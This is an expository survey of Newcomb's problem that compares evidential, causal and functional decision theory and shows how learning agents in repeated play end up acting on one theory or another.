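In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor goes with the majority in each category, she is right about 73% of the people who take one box and 89% of those who take both. She can be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers if she predicts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one, which makes her accuracy 77%.

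At that accuracy, EDT assigns an expected value of $770,000 to taking one box and $231,000 to taking both. But the opaque box is full for 31% of people, whichever rule an official then gives them. People would average about $312,000 if everyone followed CDT and about $311,000 if everyone followed EDT.

The predictor needs to know how people behave when they believe the money is real. In Neal's account, she finds out by deceiving a sample of people. She tells them that her accuracy is, say, 80%, bribes others to vouch for it, and watches what the sample does. If the resulting data support only 70% accuracy, she starts again with a lower claim, and repeats this until she can achieve the accuracy she claims.

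The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something similar in 1992. They falsely told 40 participants that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to those answers would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, although Neal notes that they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

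The problem doesn't separate EDT from CDT if participants know too much. Someone who knows her category, and how often the predictor fills the box for that category, learns nothing more about the money from her own choice, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes. Neal finds this flaw in a published story meant to make fun of two-boxers. In the story, the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that her classmates all take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty.

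To persuade one-boxers, Neal introduces an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, based on what most people would do. Participants know that the majority is, say, 70%, but not which choice it favors. Suppose a participant has no other information and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, it is 70% likely that most people do the same and that the box is full. EDT therefore recommends one box, even though nobody has studied her. Neal hopes readers will see that her choice can't improve the contents and apply the same intuition to the standard problem.

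For both of these predictors, Δ depends on when the official acts. If he converts the population after the predictor has collected her statistics, the boxes stay as they were and CDT earns $1,000 more. If he converts people to one-boxing before she collects her statistics, she finds one-boxers in every category and fills nearly all the boxes. In either case, one person's change of mind has almost no effect on the statistics. So an official who acts early enough should promote one-boxing, even though each participant would get $1,000 more by ignoring him.

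### Participants who may be simulations

Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating each participant's thoughts, which nobody can yet do. If functionalism is right that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious, and a participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. Neal concludes that CDT would then recommend taking only one box, because if she is the simulation, that choice causes the predictor to fill the real box.

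Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that if the agent thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or real, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Taking one box is better whenever she thinks the chance that she is simulated is more than about one in a thousand.

A 75% accurate predictor might toss a coin to decide whether to simulate the participant or fill the box at random. Philosophers disagree about what probability the participant should then assign to being a simulation. Some would say 1/4, because facing the boxes gives her no evidence about the coin. Others would say 1/3, because every two tosses produce, on average, two real participants and one simulation. CDT recommends taking one box on both views.

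Cooper and colleagues prove that, in a wide range of problems, beliefs of this kind can lead CDT to follow the policy that would have been best in advance. The method requires the prediction to change smoothly, or at least without jumps, as the agent's policy changes. They also suggest that an agent might identify with an exact prediction of her act even if nobody ran a simulation. That is much harder to accept, because it isn't obvious that an accurate prediction from a brain scan involves anyone she could identify with.

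### Rules that choose a policy

Other authors revise the account of what the agent is choosing, rather than her beliefs about who she is. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. F denotes the output of the agent's decision function in her present situation.

FDT: choose the act a with the highest E[Y | do(F=a)]

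CDT intervenes on the act, which leaves the prediction unchanged. FDT intervenes on F, which also changes everything that depends on F, including the predictor's model of the agent if that model is accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If we imagine one giving a different answer to a sum, we should imagine the other doing so too. A lesion doesn't perform the agent's calculation, so an FDT agent smokes in the lesion problem but takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

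Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ in whether a follower of CDT would bind herself in advance. She will accept a binding commitment to take one box if it is offered before the predictor makes a prediction, because it makes the million more likely. She will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, even if it is offered before any cancer spreads, because it does nothing for her health.

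Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation. In one of their examples, a blackmailer has a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Both EDT and CDT recommend paying once the blackmail letter has arrived. Under FDT, the agent compares always paying, which costs $1,000, with always refusing, which costs $1,000,000 times the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay. If that chance is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses even after the letter arrives.

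Applying FDT requires knowing what depends on the decision function, just as applying CDT requires knowing what the act causes. Experiments can reveal causes, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable method for finding what depends on a decision function, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that supposing a function gives an output it doesn't in fact give means supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows in ordinary logic. He asks why the agent shouldn't suppose only that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is at least possible.

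A less ambitious rule is to follow the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. With a predictor who is right 75% of the time and responds to the policy, taking one box earns $750,000 on average and taking both earns $251,000, so an agent following the rule takes one box. Let V(π) be the average reward if an official made everyone follow policy π. By this measure, no other rule can do better if all the rules use the same information and the predictor responds only to people's policies.

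1. Every rule d leads people to follow some policy π_d, so E[Y_d] = V(π_d).
2. The best-in-advance rule selects the policy π* with the highest V.
3. Therefore V(π*) ≥ E[Y_d] for every rule d.

Like the result that CDT beats other constant rules, this result is close to true by definition, but it covers more cases. In a generalized bandit, π* is the policy CDT would choose with the same information. In Newcomb's problem, π* takes one box whenever the predictor responds strongly enough to policies.

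"In advance" has to mean the moment when the official steps in. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who works from a person's DNA at birth. Anyone who asks after that what a commitment would cause will still want to take both boxes. But Cooper and colleagues define the best policy evidentially, and that policy is to take one box even here. An official who imposed it on adults would leave them $1,000 poorer on average than if they took both, so the guarantee holds only if the best policy is defined causally.

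The best policy may involve chance. Suppose people take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor then expects two-boxing with probability q(p). The average reward is

1,000 × p + 1,000,000 × (1 − q(p))

Sjölander shows that taking both boxes is best if the slope of q stays below 0.001, and taking one is best if it stays above. If the slope crosses 0.001, he looks for the p at which it equals 0.001. Suppose the predictor simulates each person twice and leaves the box empty only if both simulations take both boxes, so that q(p) = p². The best p is then 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box. The condition on the slope can also pick out the worst policy. If the predictor instead leaves the box empty when at least one simulation takes both boxes, the slope equals 0.001 at p = 0.9995, where people average slightly less than if they always took both.

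### An agent that compares policies

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a program that chooses policies in this way. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents who can't assign a probability to every hypothesis. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses that she has no basis for weighting and picks the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best.

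The experiment used a transparent box with $1 and an opaque box with $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking one box. If her accuracy is α, she predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is therefore

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

This predictor reads the policy itself, so the shift Δ is 2α − 1, and the accuracy threshold and Sjölander's threshold coincide. The expected reward is linear in p, the probability of taking one box, with slope 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. Mixing therefore can't beat the better of the two pure policies. At 80% accuracy, always taking one box earns $8 on average and always taking both earns $3.

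The program chose the best policy at each accuracy tested, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the theoretical optimum. This confirms that the software works, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism. The program was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and its worst-case expected reward equaled its ordinary expected reward. An ordinary program that compared whole policies would have made the same choices.

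*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also states that the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents", but the researchers argue for this without running any such agents on the problem. A follower of CDT would earn less above 0.55. The researchers acknowledge that a follower of EDT would take one box and earn exactly as much, though they think it would do so for the wrong reason.

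### Why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers have long teased two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In 2012, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned it into an argument that following CDT means doing what you can foresee will turn out worse, since everyone can see that taking one box has the higher average return.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells replies that the "average return" of an act is just its value according to EDT, so the argument is circular. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, where the proposed explanation for one-boxers being richer is that they choose rationally.

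Wells argues instead that one-boxers end up richer because they have better opportunities. Suppose an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only that box each month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually makes $1,000. Blue is richer but gives up $1,000 every month, and Green could not have done any better. If Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, Wells argues, one-boxers have the right kind of brain, as Blue has the right kind of eyes. Gibbard and Harper gave the original version of this reply in 1978.

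How well the comparison works depends on Δ. Green can't acquire blue eyes by learning a new decision theory, but a two-boxer could have got the million by learning one before the scan, if that would have changed what the scan showed. By the time she sees the boxes, they are already full or empty and her brain is as fixed as Green's eyes, so the causalist's advice to take both still holds. But an official deciding beforehand which decision theory to teach can't dismiss the difference in earnings as luck.

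Wells also tries to construct a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT still earns less. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. A reliable predictor has guessed which the agent will do and controls a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the prediction is that the agent will take it for free, and off if the box contains the bill and the prediction is that the agent will buy it. Otherwise the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look.

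If the predictor is never wrong, EDT values the acts like this after a look at the light:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, for instance, buying means that the predictor expected a purchase, and in that case the light can be on only if there is a cheque. So EDT recommends buying whether the light is on or off. An EDT agent who foresees this knows that looking will lead her to buy, which loses $2,000 on average. She would rather pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box for free, for an average net loss of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

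The predictor controls only the light, and the light affects earnings only through what people do. The game is therefore a generalized bandit in which the agent chooses a sequence of acts instead of one, and CDT earns more, as the earlier ranking suggests. An evidentialist may object that she would do equally well if she could bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that causalists make money even though they can't bind themselves either.

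Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports Ahmed's 2020 reply that evidentialists and causalists start Wells's game in different situations, because each knows how she will choose later. Weatherson is not persuaded, since the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. But he offers another game that avoids the objection. A player sees a fair coin land and says "up" or "down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin but predicts the player's strategy almost perfectly then guesses how it landed.

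| Coin | Player says | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, EDT recommends "down", because the demon will have foreseen that answer and will guess correctly, so the player gets 44. A player who follows EDT therefore averages 42. A causal theory by Dmitri Gallow recommends "up" after tails as well. Since the player says "up" either way, the demon learns nothing from the word and guesses at random, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 28 + 40)/4 = 127.

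Other versions of CDT agree with EDT here, so the game doesn't show that causal theories in general earn more. Weatherson uses the game to argue against appeals to earnings. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, EDT would earn more than Gallow's theory, but the prize is irrelevant to the choice after tails, the only choice on which they disagree. He concludes that evidentialists can't consistently appeal to earnings. He leaves open whether theories like FDT can. The best-in-advance rule does take the prize into account, because it compares strategies before the coin lands.

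Greene defends success as the standard by treating decision theory as an experimental science. A pharmacist tests a drug by giving it to some patients and holding everything else constant. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, but she has to say what she is varying. If she varies the act after the boxes are filled, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If she varies the theory people follow, and the predictor can respond to it, one-boxers end up richer. Greene thinks she should vary the theory, since it would be odd if being rational were a handicap.

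This is nearly Sjölander's standard, but Greene adds that a fair test requires agents with accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, and rewards that don't depend on the name of the theory they follow. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, that wouldn't count against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu drug wouldn't discredit the drug. By the same reasoning, Greene rejects the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Greene also excludes predictions made before the agent was born, since the theory the agent adopts couldn't affect them.

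Yudkowsky and Soares likewise restrict their case to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, and admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses. Schwarz offers a possible counterexample, in which a man is sure that having a child would make him miserable and believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. FDT therefore tells him to have a child, and he ends up with a worse life than a follower of CDT.

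Schwarz also points out that who does better depends on whether one starts counting before or after the blackmail letter arrives. Among people who have already received a letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusing looks better only if one also counts the people who never receive a letter because they would refuse to pay. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should count these cases, but says she needn't choose FDT. She could build an agent that follows CDT and is too proud to give in to threats. It would refuse because it preferred not to pay, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone.

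## What an agent learns to do from repeated play

So far, agents have started with correct beliefs about the averages their theory needs. An agent that faces the same choice many times can instead estimate these averages from its results. Many learning programs do little more than keep an average reward for each act and favour the act with the highest average. Whether such a program ends up acting like a follower of EDT or CDT depends on where its data come from.

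### Whose choices produce the data

Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish off-policy learning, which uses data from another agent's choices, from online learning, which uses the outcomes of the learner's own choices. A program that learns from the original clinic's records estimates the observational means and recommends treatment 1, as EDT does. If the program instead assigns treatments by coin toss, it estimates the interventional means, 40% and 30%, and recommends treatment 0, as CDT does.

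Mixing old records with a program's own results can hide which treatment is better. Suppose that, when treatments are assigned at random, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 30% with treatment 1. The program starts with records of 1,000 patients, in which none of the 200 who got treatment 0 recovered and 300 of the 800 who got treatment 1 did. If it always gives the treatment with the better average, it will never try treatment 0, because that average stays at zero while the average for treatment 1 falls only towards 30%. If it tosses a coin for each new patient but adds the results to the old records, it needs about 2,000 new patients before the two averages are equal, at 400 out of 1,200 and 600 out of 1,800. The 10-point gap would be clear much sooner if the program kept its own results separate.

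*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* points out that a learner can also confound its own experiments. Suppose the learner picks a number from a menu and gets that number as its reward. One policy is to pick the largest number, and another is to pick the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. If the learner tries the first policy only on the menu {0.2, 0.4} and the second only on {0.6, 0.9}, it gets 0.4 from the first and 0.6 from the second, so the second looks better. The first is actually better, and on an even mix of the two menus it would average 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the second. Tossing a coin to decide which policy to test removes the bias.

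Randomising doesn't help if the reward is somebody's mistaken estimate. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who bases it on the expected utility of the chosen act. The agent's behaviour then depends on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. At the clinic, an overseer who follows EDT might score each prescription by the recovery rate in the records. Treatment 1 would then score 37.5 and treatment 0 would score 0, however carefully the program randomises.

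### When the averages move with the policy

If the environment responds to the learner's policy, an act has no single average reward to estimate. Bell and colleagues study this case with a small version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box contains 5, and the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing. The learner takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor, who knows p, fills the opaque box with the same probability.

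| Probability of taking one box | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | What the learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In each row, taking both boxes pays 5 more. The predictor responds to p, not to the act the learner draws, so the learner's randomising works like an experiment carried out after the boxes are filled. A learner that tracks the average payoff of each act therefore moves towards taking both boxes, and its earnings fall towards 5.

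The result is different if the predictor foresees the act itself. If she is right 99% of the time and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, the learner's averages are the ones EDT uses, so it learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, because a program can at least produce pseudo-random choices, while someone with its source code can predict the probabilities it uses. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes an earlier experiment in which standard learners facing Newcomb's problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma learned whichever act had the highest expected utility.

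Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner settles on a policy, every act the policy still takes must have the highest average reward under that same policy. They call such a policy strongly ratifiable, after a similar idea in philosophy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes its highest-rated act almost every time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If some other act were better under the final policy, the learner would eventually rate that act higher and move away from the policy.

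In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. A strongly ratifiable policy can fall much further short of the best policy than it does in the table. In another of their examples, act 1 pays 1 point and act 2 pays 0, but both incur a penalty of 100 × (p − 1/2)² points, where p is the probability of act 1. The best policy is p = 0.505, which earns about 0.5 points on average. For any fixed p, act 1 earns one point more than act 2, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is p = 1, which earns −24.

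A learner that stops exploring can avoid this kind of loss by luck. If it starts by taking one box and never tries both, it never discovers the extra 5 and keeps earning 10.

The requirement about accurate estimates matters because averages can mislead while the policy is still changing. Suppose a learner takes one box 90% of the time for 100 rounds and 10% of the time for the next 100. Taking one box averages 9 in the first half and 1 in the second, while taking both averages 14 and 6. Over all 200 rounds, the change in policy confounds the averages. Taking one box averages 8.2 and taking both averages 6.8, because most of the one-boxing happened while the predictor expected it. If the learner pools its results, it will favour one box, even though taking both averaged 5 more in each half.

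### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues show that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards change continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it.

In one version of Death in Damascus, the agent gets 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and Death chooses a city with the same probabilities as the agent. Tossing a fair coin is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it earns the best possible average, 5. An ε-greedy learner, a common type, takes its highest-rated act except in a small share ε of rounds, when it explores. It can never toss a fair coin, so it never settles, but stays in one city until its average there drops below the other city's and then switches. With ε at 1%, it averages about 0.2 per round.

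A softmax learner can do better. It chooses higher-rated acts more often, but the probabilities change smoothly with the ratings, and it becomes less random over time. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which dying in Aleppo still yields 5. The best policy there, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, is also the only strongly ratifiable one. In thousands of simulated runs, the learner reliably found this policy as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-act problem on which softmax learners fail. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose the three acts equally often, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it.

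A learner can do better by never settling on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' game of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to mix equally, which earns −3 per game. Always playing rock would earn 0, because every game would be a draw, but the learner would soon find that paper wins. In simulations with 1% exploration, ε-greedy learners kept switching between moves at longer and longer intervals. At any given moment they nearly always play one move, so they lose less than 0.1 per game, compared with 3 if they had settled on the equal mix. Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the long-run shares of the three moves never converge.

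They do prove that if a learner becomes nearly deterministic, any acts it keeps taking a positive share of the time must be equally good when it takes each one all the time. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, so such a learner can't divide its rounds between them in stable proportions.

### Learning the value of a policy

Research on "performative" reinforcement learning deals with the same problem in settings such as recommender systems, which change the behaviour of the users they learn from. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) distinguish a performatively stable policy, which is the best one for the environment it produces, from a performatively optimal policy, which gets the most reward once the environment's response is taken into account. In problems like Bell and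 colleagues' Newcomb example, with a single state and a score based only on reward, the stable policies are exactly the strongly ratifiable ones.

Earlier work in this field tried to find stable policies by repeated retraining. The learner deploys a policy, treats the resulting environment as fixed, finds the best policy for it, and repeats the process with that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the learner takes both boxes after one round, however often the predictor was filling the opaque box.

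Chen and Huang's algorithm makes small changes to the policy and measures how total reward changes, including the effect of the environment's response. In the small Newcomb problem, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases average earnings from 7.5 to 8, so a learner that follows such increases moves towards taking one box. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm gets close to an optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment responds smoothly, the learner visits every state often enough, and a bonus for random behaviour is large compared with the environment's response. Because the algorithm optimises reward and bonus together, its policy may randomise more than it would for reward alone.

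Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies of learners that assign values directly to policies. These learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. The program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also compared policies, but it was given the payoffs from the start.

### Why low regret can mean low reward

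Regret, the usual measure of success in bandit problems, can favour the worst policy when the environment responds to the learner. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* shows this with another version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent chooses act 1 with probability p, act 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and act 2 pays p/4 more than that. The agent collects the extra p/4 in a share 1 − p of rounds, so its average reward is

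1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4

Regret is the difference between this payoff and act 2's payoff at the same p. The agent misses the extra p/4 in a fraction p of the rounds, so its regret is p²/4.

| Probability of act 1 | Act 1 pays | Act 2 pays | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with p. An agent that minimises regret therefore always chooses act 2 and gets a reward of 0.25, the lowest of any policy. It has no regret because the two acts give the same reward at p = 0, but they do so only because its policy makes both rewards low. Comparing the rewards of policies reverses the ranking, since always choosing act 1 is the best policy and always choosing act 2 yields 0.5 less.

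The theory's alternative to minimising regret works like an auction. Each of the agent's many hypotheses recommends an act and promises a reward. The highest bidder determines the act, pays its bid and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so those that repeatedly promise too much run out of money and lose influence. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance, so even those with little money can occasionally win again.

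Suppose such an agent repeatedly faces a Newcomb predictor who always predicts its choice correctly. If a hypothesis recommends one box and forecasts $1,000,000, the agent receives that amount every time it follows the recommendation. Another hypothesis may recommend both boxes and forecast $1,001,000, but the agent gets only $1,000 whenever it tests this one. The share of rounds in which the agent takes both boxes therefore tends to zero.

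EDT recommends this too, although the agent never calculates a conditional probability. Bell and colleagues' learners behave differently because their predictor knows only the probability of each act, while this one foresees the act itself. The guarantee concerns long-run averages, so it doesn't limit how much the agent loses along the way.

### Choices that come in a series

A learner may also have to make several choices in a row. Everitt and colleagues find that EDT has two natural versions for such problems. In the action-evidential version, the agent treats only its next act as evidence about the hidden state. In the policy-evidential version, it treats its whole plan as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. The two versions are the same when there is only one choice to make.

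CDT has only one version. A causal agent treats its planned acts as interventions, so they carry no information about the hidden state. Intervening on the whole plan therefore gives the same prediction for the next step as intervening on the next act alone.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference by adding a doctor to the problem of the parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half the population has the parasite. The agent loses 10 points if it becomes ill and gains 1 if it pets a kitten. It can give up 4 points to see a doctor, who removes the risk of illness. If it doesn't see the doctor, it meets a kitten with a probability of 20% if it has the parasite and 100% if it doesn't. In the agent's model of itself, it pets the kitten 80% of the time if infected and 20% if healthy.

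Both kinds of evidential agent would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it is evidence of infection. They disagree about whether to pay the doctor, which is worthwhile if the chance of illness is above 40%.

| Version | Chance of illness without the doctor | Value of skipping the doctor | Sees the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | 43% | −4.3 | Yes |
| Policy-evidential | 35% | −3.5 | No |
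| Causal | 50% | −4.4 | Yes |

The action-evidential agent expects to be somewhat reassured about its health later, if it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it. The policy-evidential agent is reassured immediately, because healthy agents are more likely to plan never to pet kittens. The causal agent would pet any kitten it met, so its figure is −4.4 rather than −5.

If an official made everyone follow the policy-evidential plan, half of them would still fall ill, and the average payoff would be −5. If the official sent everyone to the doctor, the average would be −4. So in this example the action-evidential version does as well as CDT, and the policy-evidential version does one point worse.

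*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds learning agents on the action-evidential version. These agents predict their own acts along with everything else they observe, so an act can be evidence about other agents that work in a similar way, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. A causal version of the agent would update its beliefs on what it observes but not on its own acts. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential version because it allows more cooperation, and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. They leave out the policy-evidential version, which they find hard to formalise in their setting.

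The agents' predictions provably become accurate on the histories that their behaviour actually produces, if the true description of the world, including the agent itself, is among the hypotheses they start with. An agent that has stopped taking an act may stay wrong about what that act would bring, and so may never return to it.

### The price of learning more averages

The counterfactual decision criterion does at least as well as CDT when both use correct averages, but it needs more of them. With two acts, CDT needs two averages and the criterion needs four, one for each combination of act and inclination. With ten acts, CDT needs ten and the criterion needs a hundred.

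Suppose one slot machine pays a dollar 90% of the time and the other 50%. Half the gamblers lean towards each machine, for reasons unrelated to the payouts. Two advisers see the same four trial pulls, one for each combination of machine and inclination. Each adviser recommends the machine with more wins and tosses a coin if they tie.

One adviser ignores gamblers' inclinations and compares two pulls on each machine, picking the better machine 80% of the time. The other compares the machines separately for each inclination, with only one pull on each, and picks the better one 70% of the time. Over the next 100 pulls, gamblers can expect 82 wins with the first adviser and 78 with the second. A long enough trial would close the gap, but the second adviser could never get ahead in this problem.

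In the greedy casino, where the inclination matters a great deal, using it helps immediately. After four trial pulls, the adviser who uses inclinations picks the better machine 65% of the time, and her gamblers win 34.5% of their games. Gamblers advised by her colleague, who ignores inclinations, win 30% however many trial pulls the colleague sees. The earlier simulations of this casino showed the same advantage in longer play.

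The criterion can also earn less than CDT in the short run when the inclination matters but CDT's averages are already known. In the earlier problem where each rule earned a different amount, CDT earned 0.45 per round and the criterion 0.55. Suppose an agent in that problem knows the two interventional means CDT uses from an old trial. If she also had records of people following their inclinations, she could calculate the averages the criterion needs by subtraction. Without those records, she has to choose at random for a while, which earns only 0.40 per round.

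If the agent tries each combination of act and inclination once, she will then pick the better act 70% of the time when she is inclined to act 1 and 60% of the time when she is inclined to act 0. She then earns (0.58 + 0.32)/2 = 0.45 per round, the same as CDT was already earning, so she never makes up the reward she lost by experimenting.

A longer experiment gives better estimates but sacrifices more reward. Over 40 rounds of random choices, she gives up 40 × 0.05 = 2 rewards compared with following CDT. Even if she then picks the right act for both inclinations every time, she gains 0.10 per round over CDT, so she needs another 20 rounds to make up the loss. If she has fewer than 60 rounds in total, she would do better to follow CDT than to run this experiment.
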